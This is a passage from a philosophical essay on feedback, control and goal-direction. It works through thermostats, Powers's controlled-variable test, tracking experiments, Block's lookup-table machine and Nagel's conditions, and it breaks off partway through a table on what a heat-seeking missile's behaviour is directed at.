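Suppose that K is 99 and the set point is 20 °C. When d is 0, the heater adds 19.8 degrees and the room is at 19.8 °C. When the weather warms and d rises to 10, the heater adds only 9.9 degrees and the room is at 19.9 °C. The room never quite reaches 20 °C because this heater produces heat only while there is a shortfall. The heater's output falls by almost as much as the disturbance rises, while the temperature that the thermostat responds to changes by only a tenth of a degree.

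With perfect instruments, an observer would still find the connection between room temperature and heating. According to the first equation, each hundredth of a degree of warming reduces the heating by 0.99 degrees, so the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to 1, is exactly −1. But real sensors make errors, and even a small error is large compared with the change in room temperature.

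Suppose that d varies evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, and that the thermostat's sensor makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. The heater responds to these errors as if they were real changes in temperature, so they also affect the room. Working through the equations gives these correlations:

- between the disturbance and the heating, −0.995;
- between the disturbance and the room temperature, 0.10;
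- between the room temperature and the heating, 0.01.

The heater's only sensor is in the room, so the weather can affect the heater only by changing the room's temperature. An observer with these figures, however, would naturally conclude that the heater responds to the weather and ignores the room. Room temperature and heating are uncorrelated because two effects cancel out. When the weather warms the room slightly, the heating falls, but when a sensor error makes the heater produce too much heat, room temperature and heating rise together.

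### Two heaters with the same records

One can also build a heater that really does respond to the weather and ignore the room. This heater has no indoor thermometer. It has a sensor outdoors, which an engineer has calibrated to read d, and it supplies

h = 19.8 − 0.99d.

Adding d to both sides gives a room temperature of 19.8 + 0.01d, which is 19.8 degrees when d is 0 and 19.9 when d is 10. The thermostat produces exactly the same figures, so an observer with complete records of d, h and T for both rooms could not tell which room had the thermostat. Noise would not help the observer either, because the records have the same statistical pattern if the outdoor sensor and the thermostat's sensor make random errors of the same size.

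Now someone opens a window in each room when d is 10. The draught lowers each room's temperature by 5 degrees but does not affect the outdoor sensor.

| | Thermostat: heating | Thermostat: room | Outdoor sensor: heating | Outdoor sensor: room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0, window shut | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| d = 10, window shut | 9.9 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| d = 10, window open | 14.85 | 19.85 | 9.9 | 14.9 |

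The thermostat's room cools by 0.05 degrees and the other room by the full 5. The observer has changed the room temperature without changing the outdoor reading. This separates two explanations that the records alone could not, and it does not require looking inside either heater.

The records can't distinguish the two heaters here only because nothing but the weather varied. If they had covered a month in which the occupants sometimes opened windows, an observer could have told the heaters apart without touching anything. Intervening lets the observer choose a disturbance that would distinguish the explanations, instead of waiting for one to occur. Even then, one trial may not be enough. An engineer could add a switch to the window frame so that the outdoor-sensing heater supplied 5 more degrees whenever the window opened. The heater would then pass the window test but fail to compensate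 for the heat from ten guests. Such a heater needs a separate sensor for each disturbance its designer has foreseen, whereas a thermostat compensates for anything that changes the temperature at its sensor, within the limits of the heater's power.

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby define a good regulator entirely by its results. A regulator is good if, for every value of the disturbance, its interaction with the rest of the system leads to an outcome within the goal. In their example, a hunter has to hit a bird that may come from various directions and in various lights. By this definition, both heaters regulate the room well if only the weather varies, but only the thermostat does so if the disturbances include open windows. The definition is sensible for someone who wants a warm room, but it allows two regulators to be equally good when only one uses feedback, so an observer cannot infer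 feedback from good regulation.

Opening the window also helps show which part of the loop is in control. The heating rises by almost 5 degrees, while the room temperature stays nearly the same, so the loop holds the temperature steady by letting the heating vary. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, concluded that which part is the controller depends on one's point of view, because people say the thermostat controls the heating, but the room temperature makes the thermostat switch. He is right that each part affects the other, but changing one's point of view does not change which quantity the loop holds steady.

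### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The American control theorist William Powers turned this kind of intervention into a general method for studying behaviour. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that psychologists had misunderstood feedback because they had borrowed the engineer's view of it. In an engineer's diagram of a servomechanism, the "input" arriving from outside is the reference signal, such as the setting on a dial, but psychologists took it to be a stimulus. The signal from the machine's sensor enters elsewhere in the loop, and Wiener's 1948 diagram did not show disturbances.

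Powers also argued that feedback systems control what they sense, and not their outputs, as is commonly believed. Their outputs vary as much as this control requires. For example, if a lamp next to the thermostat warms the sensor by 5 degrees, the thermostat reduces the heating until the sensor is again close to 20 degrees, and the rest of the room cools by 4.95 degrees. The owner's claim that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room is true only while the sensor and the room are at the same temperature, so the designer has to protect the sensor from lamps and draughts.

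Powers's test for the controlled variable looks for a quantity that a system protects in this way. It has four steps:

1. Propose a quantity that the system may be controlling.
2. Work out how much a disturbance should change that quantity if the system does nothing to oppose it.
3. Compare this with the change that actually occurs. If the actual change is much smaller, the system may be controlling the quantity.
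4. Check that the system has to sense the quantity to control it, for example by blocking the relevant sense.

In one of Powers's experiments, four cursors moved up and down on a screen, each with its own random disturbance, and a single handle affected all of them. Powers asked people to choose one cursor and hold it steady. He compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the handle movements and the disturbances were unrelated. Only the chosen cursor varied far less than expected. When he covered it with cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the other cursors made no difference.

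The final step matters more than Powers's brief description suggests. The comparison of variation in this experiment is passive, since it needs only records of the handle, the disturbance and the cursor. The outdoor-sensing heater would pass it easily. If heating and weather were unrelated, the temperature in its room would have a standard deviation of about 4 degrees, but the actual figure is 0.03. To discover that the heater does not sense the room's temperature, an observer would have to open a window, or cover every sensor in the room and find that the heater works just as well.

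### What a record of input and output measures

Powers claimed that experimenters who study how behaviour depends on outside events are often measuring the environment instead of the organism. He called this the behavioural illusion. For the thermostat, a graph of heating against weather has a slope of −0.99. This slope depends mostly on the room, though it could easily be mistaken for a property of the thermostat. Replacing the thermostat with one about half as sensitive, with K at 49 instead of 99, changes the slope only to −0.98. Keeping the original thermostat but moving the heater to a draughty corner, where each unit of its output warms the room half as much, nearly doubles the slope, to −1.96.

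Powers demonstrated the illusion with people in a tracking task. The cursor's position was the sum of the handle's effect and a random disturbance that the person could not see. Powers programmed the computer so that the same handle movement shifted the cursor three times as far near the edges of its range as at the centre. The graph of handle position against disturbance then changed from a straight line to the curve he had calculated from the computer's settings. Most people noticed no difference and kept the cursor as steady as before. A researcher who saw only the graph might have mistaken the curve for a law of human movement.

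Powers extended the argument to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute if each pellet requires 10 presses, and 40 times if each requires 20. If the experimenter also drops in 1 free pellet a minute, the rate of pressing will halve. Powers thought this pattern showed only that the rat was controlling its rate of feeding, though an observer could take it as evidence that requiring more presses causes effort and that free food weakens it. He said the pattern agreed with earlier experimental findings, although the agreement he cites for free food is partly qualitative. On very demanding schedules, the effort itself would disturb the result.

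If Powers is right, the simplest way to apply the behaviouristic method, recording inputs and outputs and looking for a relationship between them, can give a misleading description of the systems that most interested Rosenblueth and colleagues. This does not mean that an observer has to study internal organisation instead. Powers treated his subjects as "nothing more than a connection" between physical quantities in their environment, and he could carry out every step of his test without opening anything. His work supports a behaviouristic method in which the observer interferes with the object's surroundings.

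### A tracking experiment with three rival models

In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) gave one person a handle that moved a cursor up and down a screen, and the task was to keep the cursor level with a moving target. In the first phase, the target moved at a constant speed and took 2.8 seconds for each trip up or down. In the second, its speed changed at random between trips. In the third, the computer also added a slowly varying random disturbance to the cursor, so the cursor would have wandered even if the person had held the handle still. The person practised only for the first phase and then had a single one-minute run at each of the others.

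The third phase produced the same pattern as the thermostat with the noisy sensor. The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was −.992, so the person was cancelling the disturbance almost perfectly. The cursor's correlation with the target was .940. Its correlation was only .101 with the disturbance and .294 with the handle, even though the person could detect the disturbance only through the cursor.

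Bourbon and Powers compared these movements with the predictions of three simple models, each fitted to the first phase. The stimulus-response model moved the handle in proportion to the target's position. The "cognitive" model repeated the pattern of movement learned in practice. The control model moved the handle at a speed proportional to an error, the difference between the actual gap from cursor to target and the gap the person seemed to prefer. For this person, an error of 10 units on a screen 200 units high moved the handle at about 86 units per second. Unlike the proportional heater, this model leaves no permanent shortfall, because its handle keeps moving until the error is zero.

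The correlations between predicted and actual handle positions were:

| | Stimulus-response | Cognitive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: regular target | .977 | .977 | .989 |
| Phase 2: irregular target | .989 | .230 | .981 |
| Phase 3: irregular target and disturbed cursor | .296 | .119 | .996 |

In the second phase, the stimulus-response model did slightly better than the control model, although it takes no account of the cursor. If the experiment had ended there, it would have given no reason to think that the person was using feedback. The disturbance in the third phase played the same role as the open window. It moved the cursor without moving the target, and with this disturbance only the control model predicted what the person would do.

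Critics of this line of research have objected that the tasks are too simple and the rival models too crude. Bourbon and Powers expected behaviourists to say that nobody still believed in a stimulus-response model like theirs, and they quoted a remark that there may not be a "reflexologist" left alive. They replied that anyone who disliked their versions should produce better ones and match the results. One could let the stimulus-response model respond to the gap between cursor and target, but the person's own movements help to determine that gap, so it would no longer be an independent stimulus. In their view, this change would make the model a control system.

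The reply shows that any successful model of the task must take account of the cursor, which is the main point at issue for feedback. It is weaker evidence that the person is the particular kind of control system they describe, because a model that combined a learned plan with corrections from the cursor might predict the movements equally well. Their answer to the complaint about simplicity is also only partly convincing. A model that fails at a simple task will probably fail at harder ones, as they say, but success at a simple task is weak evidence of success at harder ones, and they admit that a model that works in a simple situation might need "considerable revision" in a complex one. The detailed results also come from one practised person, tested by researchers who had a theory to defend.

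Powers originally used disturbances in his experiment that rose and fell in a regular wave, and a critic suggested that people might be memorising them. If so, they could have cancelled the disturbances from memory, much as the outdoor-sensing heater cancels the weather without sensing the room. Powers found this hard to take seriously, because people had no way to compare their movements with the invisible wave, but he switched to disturbances from a random-number routine that would repeat only after 37,000 hours.

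The simple control model failed in another experiment. In a comment printed with Bourbon and Powers' paper, Powers describes how he and the psychologist Richard Marken secretly reversed the connection between handle and cursor, so that every correction made the error worse. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both drove the cursor away from the target faster and faster. The person then recovered, but the model did not until Powers and Marken gave it a second level of control that reversed the direction of the correction when it detected a runaway. A household thermostat has no second level, so if its wires were crossed it would go on heating a hot room. An observer can therefore use disturbances to distinguish between feedback systems as well as to detect feedback.

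### Whether an observer can identify feedback from outside

Philosophers had argued for twenty years about whether feedback is enough for purpose when Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback itself "on more or less intuitive grounds". Critics such as Taylor had instead attacked the 1943 essay's behaviouristic assumptions and its use of the word "teleological". The essay's narrower class of teleological behaviour depends on feedback, so if an observer cannot identify feedback from outside, that class has no behaviouristic basis.

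The two heaters support Wimsatt's concern. The thermostat's two equations describe a loop, but their solution, h = 19.8 − 0.99d, describes a one-way chain from weather to heating and gives the same numbers. Feedback also requires that if something other than the weather changed the room temperature, the heating would change to oppose it. An observer can check this from outside, but only with some knowledge of the surroundings.

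The observer has to know what the disturbance would have done on its own. If the air outside cools by 10 degrees and a room stays at 20, the room may have a thermostat, or it may have very thick walls. Bourbon and Powers knew the exact effect of the disturbance because their computer added it to the cursor. Someone studying an animal in a field, or an unfamiliar machine, would have to work out the effect from physics and could get it wrong.

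Some things resist disturbance without any control system. A lamp hanging from the ceiling swings back when someone pushes it, but it returns only the energy that the push gave it. The thermostat draws on a separate supply of energy to oppose the change, so the furnace burns more fuel when the window opens. The 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour helps to separate the two cases, and an observer could apply it from outside with a fuel meter.

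Breaking a loop is usually less informative than disturbing it. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, discusses a greylag goose rolling an egg back to her nest with her bill. If someone takes the egg away, she continues the movement. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen concluded in 1938 that this was a fixed action pattern, which runs to its end once started. Marken suggests instead that the goose is trying to restore the pressure of the egg against her bill. He compares her with people in a tracking task who keep moving the mouse after the computer has secretly disconnected it from the cursor.

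Both explanations predict that the neck will keep moving, so removing the egg does not show which is correct. Likewise, if someone disconnects the furnace on a cold day, a thermostat's switch stays on, but so does the switch of a timer in its heating period. A more informative test would be to push the egg gently to one side and see whether the goose's neck moves to compensate.

### From a controlled variable to a purpose

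Even a successful test may leave some doubt about which variable a system controls. Marken describes three proposals about how a baseball fielder catches a fly ball. The fielder may run so that the ball's image, as the fielder sees it, moves in a straight line, has zero acceleration, or rises at a constant speed. These conditions often occur together, so an observer would need disturbances that affect them differently. This is easy with a thermostat, because a lamp can make the sensor warmer than the room, but it takes considerable ingenuity with a fielder. Each experiment can also rule out only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

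Writers also disagree about whether a controlled variable is a purpose. Marken thinks it is, and follows Powers in treating purposeful behaviour as equivalent to control, because both produce intended results despite unpredictable disturbances. His example is a friend who tries to keep a fingertip level with yours as you move your hand. You can see the friend's movements as effects of yours or as directed toward staying level, and Marken recommends the test to decide between the two. But the test measures only resistance to disturbances. A thermostat can resist the effect of an open window without showing that it intends the result, unless we have already decided that intending a result is the same as controlling it.

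Nahas sides with critics who hold that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. These critics could accept every result in the tracking experiments and still deny that a thermostat has a purpose. Powers's test cannot be used to answer them, because a person and a thermostat can both pass it, and so it does not distinguish agents from other systems.

Powers used "purpose" as another name for a "natural reference signal", one that is set by processes inside an organism and that nobody can adjust directly from outside, so he did not apply the word to every system that passes the test. A thermostat's reference signal is the position of a dial, which its user turns. By this standard, an observer who opens the window can discover that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, but has not yet found a purpose that belongs to the thermostat.

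## Goal-direction as a matter of internal organisation

Whether a system sets its own reference value, as Powers required for a purpose, depends on how it works inside. Some philosophers go further and argue that behaviour is goal-directed because of the system's internal organisation. If they are right, an observer needs the functional study that Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside to identify purpose.

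One reason to look inside a system is that different causes can produce the same movements. The American philosopher Ned Block observes that the same motions may be throwing if one mental cause produces them and "a dance to get the ants off" if another does. A behaviourist could tell the two apart by brushing off the ants and seeing whether the person stops. Showing that behaviour is not enough requires an example in which no further test of behaviour could distinguish the causes.

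### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, so two systems could differ in intelligence even if they would respond alike to every possible stimulus. His example is a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. They might model those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

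The machine has a sensible reply to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant.

A behaviourist might object that nobody could build the machine. By Block's own figures, if 10^15 sentences of twenty words make sense, a conversation of 100 sentences can take 10^1500 forms, more than the number of particles in the universe. A behaviourist might also object that the machine would run out of replies after an hour, so an observer who kept talking would expose it. Block replies that programmers could in principle prepare the machine for a test of any given length, and that no human could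 pass a test lasting five hundred years. He also thinks the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every possible case. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, denies that the machine's processing matters even here, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence.

Block's defence of his machine works better against a definition than against a method of classification. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify animals and machines that people meet, and nobody will meet Block's machine because it would need more parts than the universe has particles. Block anticipated a similar objection and replied that nobody had given any reason to expect the behaviourist's idea of intelligence to be fruitful in research. But there was such a reason in the case of purpose,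 because the comparison with a light-chasing machine led Rosenblueth to purpose tremor.

The example also probably does not carry over from intelligence to goals. A thermostat can be a lookup table with two rows, one that turns the furnace on below 20 °C and one that turns it off at 20 °C or above. A torpedo that steers only by the present direction of its target needs a table of 360 rows, one for each degree. Both machines would pass Powers's test. Unlike the pun, the torpedo's track as it follows a ship could be one that its programmers had never imagined, because the track depends on the ship's movements as well as on the table.

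A table could instead list whole histories of readings. If the torpedo took one reading a second for five minutes, the table would need 360^300 rows, or about 10^767, and the programmers would have settled every turn in advance. This torpedo would still turn when the ship turns and end up where the ship is, but it is much closer to Block's machine, and one may feel that the programmers have done the pursuing for it. If having a goal means correcting errors, the torpedo has one, whatever the size of its table. But if it means working out what to do for the sake of an end, the torpedo lacks a goal for the same reason that Block's machine lacks intelligence.

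### Persistence, plasticity and Nagel's conditions

Philosophers who wanted to define goal-direction by the correction of errors had to say what kind of organisation produces it. They started from two signs, plasticity and persistence, which Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* using wording from the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. A target-seeking torpedo is plastic because it can reach the ship from the north or the south, and persistent because it turns when the ship turns. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made plasticity central to his account of teleology in 1947, and Kodaj still builds a definition on plasticity in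 *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*.

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff defined the idea more exactly and called it directive correlation. Let c be an earlier circumstance, e a later condition in the surroundings, and r the system's response. Suppose c affects both e and r, and the goal G comes about only if r matches e. The response and the surroundings are directively correlated toward G if they match for every value of c in some range. For a heated room, c might be a change in the weather, e the heat the room then loses, and r the heat the heater supplies. The room stays warm if r equals e, whatever the weather.

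Like Conant and Ashby's definition of a good regulator, this definition does not require feedback, so the heater with only an outdoor sensor satisfies it as long as nobody opens a window. It is therefore broader than the 1943 class of teleological behaviour, which is limited to behaviour controlled by feedback.

Nagel set out his own account in *The Structure of Science* in 1961. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel endorsed the approach of Sommerhoff and of Wiener's group more than any other, partly because it applied equally well inside and outside biology. For a system with two parts whose states are A and B, one can write his conditions like this:

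1. The system is in the goal state G for some pairs (A, B) and not for others.
2. Within certain ranges, the laws of nature allow any value of A to occur together with any value of B at the same moment.
3. The system is in G with the pair (A₀, B₀). If A changed to A₁ while B stayed at B₀, the system would leave G.
4. For every A₁ in some range, B in fact changes to a value B₁ such that (A₁, B₁) is again in G.

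In the heated room, A is the temperature the room would have without heating, B is the number of degrees the heater adds, and G is the state in which the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The room starts in G with (A, B) = (0, 19.8). If warmer weather raised A to 10 and the heating did not change, the room would reach 29.8 °C. The thermostat instead cuts the heating to 9.9 degrees, and the room stays in G at 19.9 °C. The second condition holds because a heater that is not connected to a thermostat can give out any amount of heat in any weather.

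Nagel's later example, which Bedau simplifies, is the way mammals keep their blood at about 90 per cent water. When the concentration moves away from that level, the kidneys and the muscles both correct it. The kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

Bedau puts the 1943 essay among the accounts that define goal-direction by internal causal structure, such as a negative feedback loop. Nahas reads the essay in nearly the opposite way, finding no appeal to the inside of the object. As the example of the two heaters showed, an observer can detect a loop from outside, but the observer then learns something about how the system works.

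### The marble and the pendulum

A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point on the sides and rolls back after a push. A pendulum behaves the same way, and air resistance eventually brings it to rest at the bottom of its swing. Bedau calls the task of excluding such things the equilibrium problem. Nagel took it seriously because he thought the term "goal-directed" would no longer distinguish anything if it applied to nearly every process that settles down.

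His second condition is meant to exclude systems like the pendulum. If a pendulum's bob weighs 10 newtons and hangs 10 degrees from the vertical, the force pulling it back is 10 × sin 10°, or 1.7 newtons. The displacement fixes this force, so the pendulum has no second part that could have responded differently. A thermostat system does have such a part, because its furnace could have stayed off while the room cooled.

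The trouble is to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau works through six versions of the condition, some of them Nagel's and some that a defender might try, and finds a fault in each:

| What the condition requires | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
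| At least two restoring variables that work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| Deflecting and restoring variables are independent | Most working goal-directed systems fail, because they balance the two |
| The two are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | The marble qualifies, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
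| The connection between the two is not simple and direct | One can make a pendulum's connections as indirect as one likes |

The thermostat illustrates the fourth objection. While it is working, a value of 10 for A always goes with 9.9 for B, so the two are no more independent than a pendulum's displacement and its restoring force. The British philosopher Andrew Woodfield made criticisms of this kind, and in 1977 Nagel answered with the fifth version. His example was Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The balance therefore depends on how the parts are connected, and the laws of nature alone would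 not produce it.

Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since it no longer returns to its place if someone breaks the bowl. But an unhitched governor still has arms that can stand at various angles, while a marble without its bowl has no restoring force left that could vary. Nagel could require that the correcting part still have states of its own once separated. A furnace, a kidney and a governor's arms meet this requirement, but the slope of a bowl does not.

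This amendment also handles Bedau's most elaborate example. He imagines a steel bob on a rubber band above an electromagnet. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of the band. The magnet has states of its own, but its current does not rise when the bob moves away, so the system fails Nagel's fourth condition. Bedau is right that adding complexity never turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system, but he has not shown that adding the right kind of connection could not.

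A star is a harder case. If something compresses the core of a star like the sun, the core heats up and nuclear fusion releases more energy, which expands the core and cools it again. Like a furnace, the star uses stored energy to oppose the disturbance. The amended condition excludes it only because the temperature and density of the gas fix its rate of fusion, so there is no separate part to disconnect. This is a weak reason to say that a thermostat has a goal and a star does not, and anyone who thinks the difference between them is large will want another explanation.

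Whether a system meets the condition also depends on what scientists know. As Suppes describes it, Nagel accepted that two variables count as independent when no known law connects them, so a system could stop counting as goal-directed once physicists discovered a law connecting its variables. Nagel had already pointed out that before Newton, people regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed that bodies have natural places. He thought it at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

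Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behaviour benefits nobody. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as it did before, but now it helps the creature or the people achieve a goal. Bedau concludes that benefit is at least part of what the plain marble lacks. If he is right, studying a system's internal organisation cannot settle whether it has a goal.

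The two examples may show only that the marble has a function and is part of a larger system that has a goal. A gun's barrel is also part of such a system when a gunner is firing at an aircraft, but the barrel has no goal. Bedau's condition is also awkward for the torpedo that circles back toward the ship that launched it. Hitting that ship benefits none of the crew, yet the torpedo pursues it as accurately as any other. Bedau allows that someone need only have intended the behaviour to be of value, and the navy did intend the torpedo to hit ships, but then the torpedo's goal depends on the navy's intention.

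### Whether a goal needs an inner representation

Nagel's conditions can hold in a system that has no part standing for G. Woodfield and the American philosopher Fred Adams both thought that having a goal requires something more. Woodfield held that a system has a goal if it is in an inner state that is a desire or closely analogous to one. Adams required an inner state that represents the goal, together with feedback about how far the system is from it. A good reason for their view is that a torpedo's goal is supposed to explain its turns even if it never reaches a ship. An impact that never happens cannot explain those turns, so it seems that something present in the torpedo has to represent the goal.

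A thermostat appears to meet Adams's requirement, because the position of its dial corresponds to a temperature and its mechanism responds to the difference between that temperature and the room's. It is less clear that Watt's governor does. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor regulates an engine's speed without representing it. He contrasted it with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and moves the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps. Instead, its arms, its valve and the engine continuously affect one another.

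A little mechanics shows where the desired speed comes from. If the arms have length L and the spindle turns at ω radians per second, then, ignoring friction and the weight of the linkage, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (ω²L),

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose that the arms are 0.3 metres long and that the linkage leaves the valve fully open at 50 degrees and shuts it at 60. The arms stand at 50 degrees when the spindle makes 68 revolutions a minute, and at 60 degrees when it makes 77, so the governor holds the engine somewhere between those speeds. If an engineer fits arms 0.4 metres long, the range falls to between 59 and 67.

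Contrary to van Gelder, the angle of the arms arguably does represent the engine's speed, since it varies with the speed and the valve responds to it, much as a thermostat responds to the bend in its metal strip. But that is the engine's present speed, and a goal would be the speed the engine ought to have. No part of the governor changes with that speed, which depends on the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage. If these features counted as representing the goal, the shape of a bowl would also represent the place where a marble comes to rest, and the requirement that a system represent its goal would no longer exclude anything.

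If the requirement is strict enough to exclude the bowl, it probably excludes the governor as well. This is a serious objection, because Bedau and Nagel both use the governed steam engine as a plain example of a goal-directed system. The difference between the governor and the thermostat also seems too slight to determine which of them is goal-directed. An engineer could mount the governor's weights on sliding collars and mark the arms with speeds. The governor would then have something very like a dial, but it would control the engine exactly as before.

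A system can regulate something without an inner representation of its goal. It may still need one for other abilities that people associate with having a goal, such as giving up one means and trying another.

### Means that the system has learned

Ralph Barton Perry thought that purpose required an ability of this kind, not just regulation. In his view, an act has a purpose only if the agent has learned it as a means to an end and selects it because it leads to that end. A cat that has learned to press a latch, and presses it when it wants to leave a box, would meet this condition. A thermostat would not, because its switch runs the furnace whether or not the furnace has ever warmed the room.

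An engineer could build a controller that comes closer to goal-direction. It would have a heater and a cooler but no indication of which is which, and it would try each one and keep using whichever brought the room nearer to 20 °C. If someone later swapped the connections, the controller would push the temperature away from 20 °C for a while and then recover, as people did when Powers and Marken secretly reversed their control handle. Whether a machine has learned its means is therefore a matter of internal organisation that an observer can test without opening the machine.

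Perry's condition also fits Block's example, because Block's machine had never learned that a reply worked. Block suggested, without claiming to know, that what the machine lacks may have to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning.

However, the condition is too strict as a test of goal-direction in general. Bedau opens his paper with a woodpecker hunting for grubs as an obvious example of a goal-directed system, and it would be odd to drop the example if the bird turned out to have hatched with its technique. Perry's condition picks out a more flexible group of goal-directed systems. It also depends partly on a system's past. A factory could copy the trained controller's settings into a second controller, which would then run the heater correctly without having learned to do so.

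In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a different kind of organisation, a network of means and ends that helps the system to maintain itself. Goals are temporary attractors within this network, states toward which the system's activity tends for a time. They set three minimal requirements for real teleological behaviour. The system has to initiate an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or change strategy while carrying the action out, and finish in a meaningful way, for example by registering success and moving on, or by abandoning the goal coherently. The thermostat easily compensates for disturbances but does poorly on finishing, because it neither moves on to another goal when the room is warm nor gives up when the furnace has run out of fuel. A marble also tends toward an attractor, so their account relies on the network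 of means and ends to avoid the equilibrium problem.

### Goals that depend on the surroundings

The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleagues have moved the explanation of goal-direction back outside the system. Their field theory holds that an entity is goal-directed because a larger field surrounds it and guides it wherever it wanders. *Field goals* gives the examples of a sunflower whose head follows the sun and an autonomous car that uses satellite signals to head for a waypoint. According to the paper, the sunflower's head would stop without the sun's rays because it would have no direction to follow.

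Field theory usefully corrects accounts that look only inside the system. A torpedo's mechanism is the same in an empty sea as near a ship, but an observer sees it pursue something only when a ship is near. Field theory also suggests an experiment, similar to the last step of Powers's test, in which the observer screens the system from the field and checks whether it still holds its course.

But the field alone does not seem to fix the goal. If an engineer builds two light-chasing machines and reverses the steering in one, then in the same room with the same lamp, one approaches the light and the other moves away from it. Likewise, two thermostats in the same weather will keep their rooms at different temperatures if their dials are set differently. The heads of young sunflowers swing back toward the east at night, when there are no rays to follow, so an internal daily rhythm must account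 for that part of the movement. A gravitational field also guides the marble from any point on the bowl. The John Templeton Foundation's grant description, *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory*, acknowledges that more work is still needed on what counts as a directing field and on how fields direct the things inside them.

Philosophers had reached no consensus on necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-direction, so Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, postponed the search for them and tried to make goal-direction something a biologist can measure. They treated it as a matter of degree and divided it into at least two partly independent components.

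A thermostat shows why persistence and plasticity might need separate measurements. One could measure its persistence by the share of a disturbance it removes, which was 99 per cent when the open window would have cooled the room by 5 degrees but the room cooled by only 0.05. One could measure its plasticity by the range of conditions from which it can bring the room back to 20 °C. If the heater can add at most 25 degrees, the thermostat fails once the unheated room would be colder than about −5 °C. A heater twice as powerful would extend the range to about −30 °C without making the thermostat more sensitive. A marble's persistence and plasticity can also vary separately. In a small steep bowl, a steady breeze barely moves the marble but a moderate knock sends it over the rim, while in a wide shallow bowl the breeze moves it further but the same knock does not dislodge it.

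Measurements like these would let biologists compare a migrating cell with a hunting animal without first agreeing on a definition. They would not solve the equilibrium problem, because a marble in a steep enough bowl could score higher for persistence than many animals.

McShea's group still gives internal organisation a role. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) acknowledge "a seeming contradiction" between their claims that goal-direction comes from external fields and that agency needs the right hierarchical structure inside. They resolve it by distinguishing goal-directed systems from self-directed ones. On their view, a torpedo that follows the sound of a ship can be goal-directed without being an agent. To be an agent, it would also need an internal hierarchy through which it could direct itself.

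## The heat-seeking missile: what its behaviour is directed at

A torpedo that follows the sound of a ship will also follow a loudspeaker playing a recording of that sound. So someone who accepts that the torpedo has a goal may still wonder whether the goal is the ship or the sound. The heat-seeking missile is a good example for this question because pilots regularly use decoys against it.

The missile has a sensor in its nose that detects infrared radiation, which all warm objects give off. The sensor measures how far the source is from the centre of its view, and the missile steers to reduce this error.

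### Five descriptions of one flight

Suppose a fighter launches the missile at an enemy bomber, and the missile follows the bomber through two turns and destroys it. Its goal could have been at least five things, which are to bring its error signal to zero, to reach the hottest source in view, to reach an aircraft, to reach an enemy aircraft, or to destroy an aircraft. Because the missile achieved all five, neither this flight nor a hundred like it would show which one was the goal. The bomber's hot engines turn with it, so the missile's turns do not show whether it is following the engines or the bomber.

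Unusual flights help distinguish between the missile's possible goals. A pilot under attack can release a flare, which gives off more infrared radiation than the aircraft's engines. The missile might also hit a friendly aircraft, its warhead might fail, or its sensor might jam so that the error signal stays at zero while the missile flies past everything. The table shows which goals the missile would achieve in each case.

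| Possible goal | Destroys enemy aircraft | Hits flare | Destroys friendly aircraft | Hits enemy aircraft, warhead fails | Sensor jams at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero error signal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hottest source in view | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
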